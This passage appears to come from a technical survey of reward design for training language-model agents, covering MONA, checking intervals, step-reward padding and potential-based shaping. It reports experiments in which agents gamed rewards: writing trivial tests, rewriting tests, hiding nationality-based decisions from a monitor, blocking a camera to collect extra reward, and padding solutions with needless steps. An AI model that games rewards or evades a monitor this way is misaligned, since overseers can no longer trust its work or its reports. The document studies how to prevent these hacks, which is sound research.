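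Varying the turn limit during training was more reliable and needed no judge. It raised GRPO's success rate on DeepCoder-MT from 29.2% to 38.1% with a quarter of the turns. Step quality stayed stable or improved slightly during training.

### The effect of the checking rate alone

None of these experiments on language-model agents changes only how often the same judge checks a run. In SeekJudge's comparisons, the judge always reads the whole run, and only the way its scores are used changes. Zhu and colleagues compare different sources of step rewards. BEACON comes closest with the version that ignores half of the subgoals, but a program detects them, and ignoring subgoals also reduces the total reward.

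*Large Reward Models* (2026), a study of robots, compares calling a fixed reward model every 5, 10 or 16 steps. Calling it every five steps instead of every ten doubled the number of calls without consistently improving success. Results were fairly stable across all three intervals for rewards based on task completion or progress, but were worse at 16 steps for rewards based on comparing two moments. The study suggests that a reward model called frequently often judges nearly identical states, while a long interval applies an old verdict to a situation that has changed. One step by a coding agent can change much more than one movement by a robot, so the best interval may be different for coding agents.

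A similar experiment with language-model agents would need repeated training runs. If results vary by 2 points from one training run to the next, as Wan and colleagues estimated, measuring the difference between two checking rates with a standard error of 1 point takes eight runs at each rate.

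## What training rewards when nothing between checks is judged

When developers reward an agent only at checks, it learns whatever tends to earn a good verdict there. Suppose the calendar run has only one check, after step 30, and the agent passes it if the test passes. Rewriting the test then earns the same reward as fixing the bug and takes less work, so training makes the agent more likely to rewrite the test. A judge that looked at that edit by itself would have rejected it, but the check covers only the state after step 30, not how the agent got there.

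The distance between checks limits how many steps such a strategy can take only if later verdicts never affect the reward for steps before the previous check. Most training methods don't meet this condition. GRPO, for example, also credits an early step for what it made possible much later.

### Training that doesn't pass later results back

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer forecasts how useful each step will be for the rest of the task, and the step is rewarded only for this forecast and any immediate result. Leaving out discounting, ordinary training rewards step *t* with

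$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

while MONA rewards it with

$$r_t + A_t$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *T* is the last step and *A*ₜ is the overseer's forecast. The aim is to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developer didn't want, when the hack takes several steps.

Suppose an agent writes tests and then code that has to pass them. A judge scores thorough tests 0.8 and easy tests 0.7. The code later passes half of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones.

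| What determines the reward for writing the tests | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict plus the later result | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| The judge's verdict only | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The later result only | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Training favours easy tests whenever the later result counts, even if the judge assesses every step and scores thorough tests higher. If the later result doesn't count, the judge can prevent this without recognising easy tests as a trick, as long as it doesn't score them higher than thorough ones.

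Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three artificial tasks, with the same rewards for both. In the first, the model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote the code. A judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. It earned a high reward but did badly on separate, thorough tests, where the MONA agent did better despite earning a lower reward.

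In the second task, the same model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

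The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the training data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent collected extra reward by blocking the camera in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. For the MONA agent, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

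The researchers designed all three tasks to allow a multi-step hack. The results show that cutting the link to later rewards can prevent such hacks, but not how often they would arise in ordinary work.

### What the approval has to be based on

MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer wouldn't foresee. How much performance this loses depends on the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecast exactly matches how well an expert would do from the resulting state, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. For the models of early 2025, they considered more monitoring a better first step than MONA.

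Heath replaced the perfect forecasts in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. This pilot doesn't show whether learned approval is safe, because the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to hack the reward.

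The approval also can't depend on what actually happens next. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, unchanging model decide each loan from the agent's summary and used the result as the approval. The agent's summaries again led to decisions that depended on nationality. Estimating a state's value by restarting the agent from it also uses real results, so rewards based on restarts would probably bring the problem back.

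### Approval every *k* steps

Suppose the judge gives approval only after every *k* steps, all the steps in a segment share that reward, and no reward passes back across a check. Each segment then works like one large step in MONA. Training doesn't reward the agent for using one segment to set up a hack that succeeds in a later one, unless the judge approves of the setup. Within a segment, however, it rewards any sequence of steps that earns approval at the end, as ordinary training does. This is an inference from MONA's argument, since neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath trained a language-model agent this way.

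The closest evidence comes from Camera Dropbox, where Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of future reward the training took into account. As this horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often. With noisy forecasts, agents trained with a short horizon often could not do the task at all, but agents trained with some intermediate horizons still did it well without hacking.

In a modified version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to hacking. The safe length of a segment therefore depends on the number of steps in the shortest harmful strategy. Developers rarely know this number, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend estimating it conservatively.

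The horizon in these experiments moved forward with every step, so the periods it covered overlapped. Farquhar and colleagues note that overlapping horizons affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. With fixed segments of *k* steps, the first step is rewarded for what happens over all *k* steps, and the last only for its own effect on the verdict. These segments don't overlap, so they may be somewhat safer than a moving horizon of the same length, but nobody has tested that either.

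The protection across segments depends on three conditions:

- The reward for a segment includes no later verdict and no share of the final result.
- The judge bases its approval on a forecast, without seeing what happens after the segment.
- The judge can assess the whole segment accurately.

The first condition can hurt performance. BEACON, for example, did far worse on ALFWorld when its rewards left out the final result. But BEACON rewards completed subgoals, and a judge's forecast of how useful a segment will be might be a better substitute for the final result than those are.

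The third condition favours short segments. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately and small enough that it can't do unacceptable damage on its own. The judges that Han and colleagues tested did best when judging one or two actions at a time. If longer segments are unavoidable, the judge should at least read the steps as well as the final state. Unpredictable checks on individual steps can make hacks within a segment less rewarding.

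Even if all three conditions hold, the setup for a hack may happen to earn approval in its own segment, and the agent can then learn to exploit it in the next. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for long hacks. This kind of training also doesn't prevent a model from pursuing such a strategy because of something it learned elsewhere.

### When more verdicts give the agent more to exploit

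Judging every step shortens the sequences that can go unexamined, but it also gives the agent more rewards to collect. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Their judge explained and marked each step of a solution, then gave a verdict on the whole. One of their rules combined the two:

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

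Here *k* is the number of steps marked correct, *n* is the total number of steps, and *y* is 1 if the judge accepts the solution and 0 otherwise.

The model learned to split simple operations into needless steps. In one example, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between rounds 80 and 270 of training. If two of the original 19 steps were wrong, adding 20 easy, correct ones would raise the share of correct steps from 89% to 95% and the reward by 0.02. When all solutions to a problem receive the same final verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even this small gain into a full-sized advantage.

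Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues also tested three other rules. The accuracy figures are averages over MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

| Reward rule | Accuracy | Problem during training |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | 41.1% | None if the rule also enforced a strict answer format |
| Solution's advantage only for steps whose own verdict agrees with it | 44.0% | Needless steps, unless the rule penalised them |
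| Final verdict plus step rewards divided by the number of steps | 41.2% | Solutions collapsed into one step, unless the rule penalised this |

The rule that added the share of correct steps did worst. The ranking of the others is uncertain because each AIME has only 30 questions and one question changes the average by 1.1 points. The changes in the number of steps are stronger evidence. When the rule divided step rewards by the number of steps, each step in a solution with ten correct steps earned 0.1, while a solution written as one correct step earned 1 for that step.

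Rewarding only the final verdict worked because extra steps earned no reward by themselves. The judge still read every step, so the checking rate was 100% even with one reward per solution. But giving one reward per solution did not prevent exploitation by itself. Without the format rules, the model learned to add unrelated problems it could solve, and the judge accepted these solutions while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero.

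The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists meaningless repetition and overly short reasoning among the common results of flawed rewards. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that repeated unnecessary steps to collect step rewards, and tests two remedies. One subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can never add reward. The other rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so most terms cancel when summed and the total stays bounded.

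*Stop Summation* (2025) instead bases a solution's value on its lowest step score, which padding can't raise. Even so, its training also collapsed when the baseline used for comparison penalised solutions with more steps, and the model began writing solutions as a single, very long step.

*Cliff* (2026) examines rewards for the sound part of a solution before its first mistake. Padding can't increase the reward if every correct solution scores higher than every incorrect one and an incorrect solution can't score higher by making its sound part longer. But the second condition also removes the reward for real progress. A developer who wants to reward progress needs a judge that can distinguish it from padding.

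If an agent earns one point for every ten-step segment that passes, it can earn 4 points for finishing a task in 40 steps and 8 for stretching the same task to 80. Averaging the segment scores instead of adding them removes that gain, but the agent can still add easy segments to reduce the effect of a bad one.

### Subgoal rewards that the agent can collect twice

An agent can also earn more by repeating a subgoal. If it earns 1 whenever it turns on a phone's cellular service, it can earn 2 by turning the service on, off and on again. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a real case from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

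Paying for each subgoal only once prevents this, but the agent then loses nothing by undoing a subgoal later. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a more general solution. The developer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

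If *γ* = 1 and the potential is the number of subgoals currently complete, turning the service on, off and on again earns 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Any loop that returns to the same state earns zero.

This extra reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Over a whole run, the potentials in between cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. The agent can't change the first state's potential, and the developer sets the last state's to zero. From any state *s*, the extra reward lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can lead to worse behaviour.

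The potential can be any function of the state, so it can be a judge's estimate of the chance of success. Rewarding the agent for the change in that estimate between checks leaves the best behaviour unchanged, even if the estimates are wrong. The developer has to use the same estimate for the end of one segment and the start of the next, or the terms won't cancel. Accurate estimates still help, because the agent gets the reward for a good step sooner.

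But the guarantee rules out partial credit. It requires the final potential to be zero, so an agent that completes three of nine subgoals and then fails earns the same total as one that completes none. The shaping rewards also have no effect if a developer adds them to each run's total and trains with GRPO. Every run in a GRPO group starts from the same state, so the rewards change every total in the group by the same amount. They help only with methods that compare rewards from each step onwards.

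Giving partial credit for subgoals that are complete at the end of a run provides a useful training signal from failed runs, but it can change which behaviour gets the most reward. Suppose success is worth 1, and each of four subgoals is worth 0.3 if it is complete at the end. A risky approach succeeds half the time, completing all four subgoals when it does and none when it doesn't. Its average reward is 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1. A safe approach that always completes all four subgoals but never succeeds gets 1.2, so training favours it.

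Some other rewards do no such harm on a particular task. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition for this. In every situation the agent may face, each action that is best for the total of the step rewards must also be best for the final outcome. A misleading score at a single step is therefore harmless if the condition still holds. They warn that a score based only on the latest observation can easily break this condition because it ignores earlier evidence.

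Potential-based rewards don't change which behaviour earns the most reward from the final check, even if that behaviour is rewriting a test, so they suit tasks where the developer trusts the check. MONA is designed to change which behaviour earns the most reward, for tasks where a long strategy could fool the final check. Combining the two removes the guarantee that the highest-reward behaviour stays the same. If developers reward the agent only for the change in the judge's estimate within each segment, no later terms cancel the judge's mistakes, and the agent learns to raise the estimate whether or not the work has improved.
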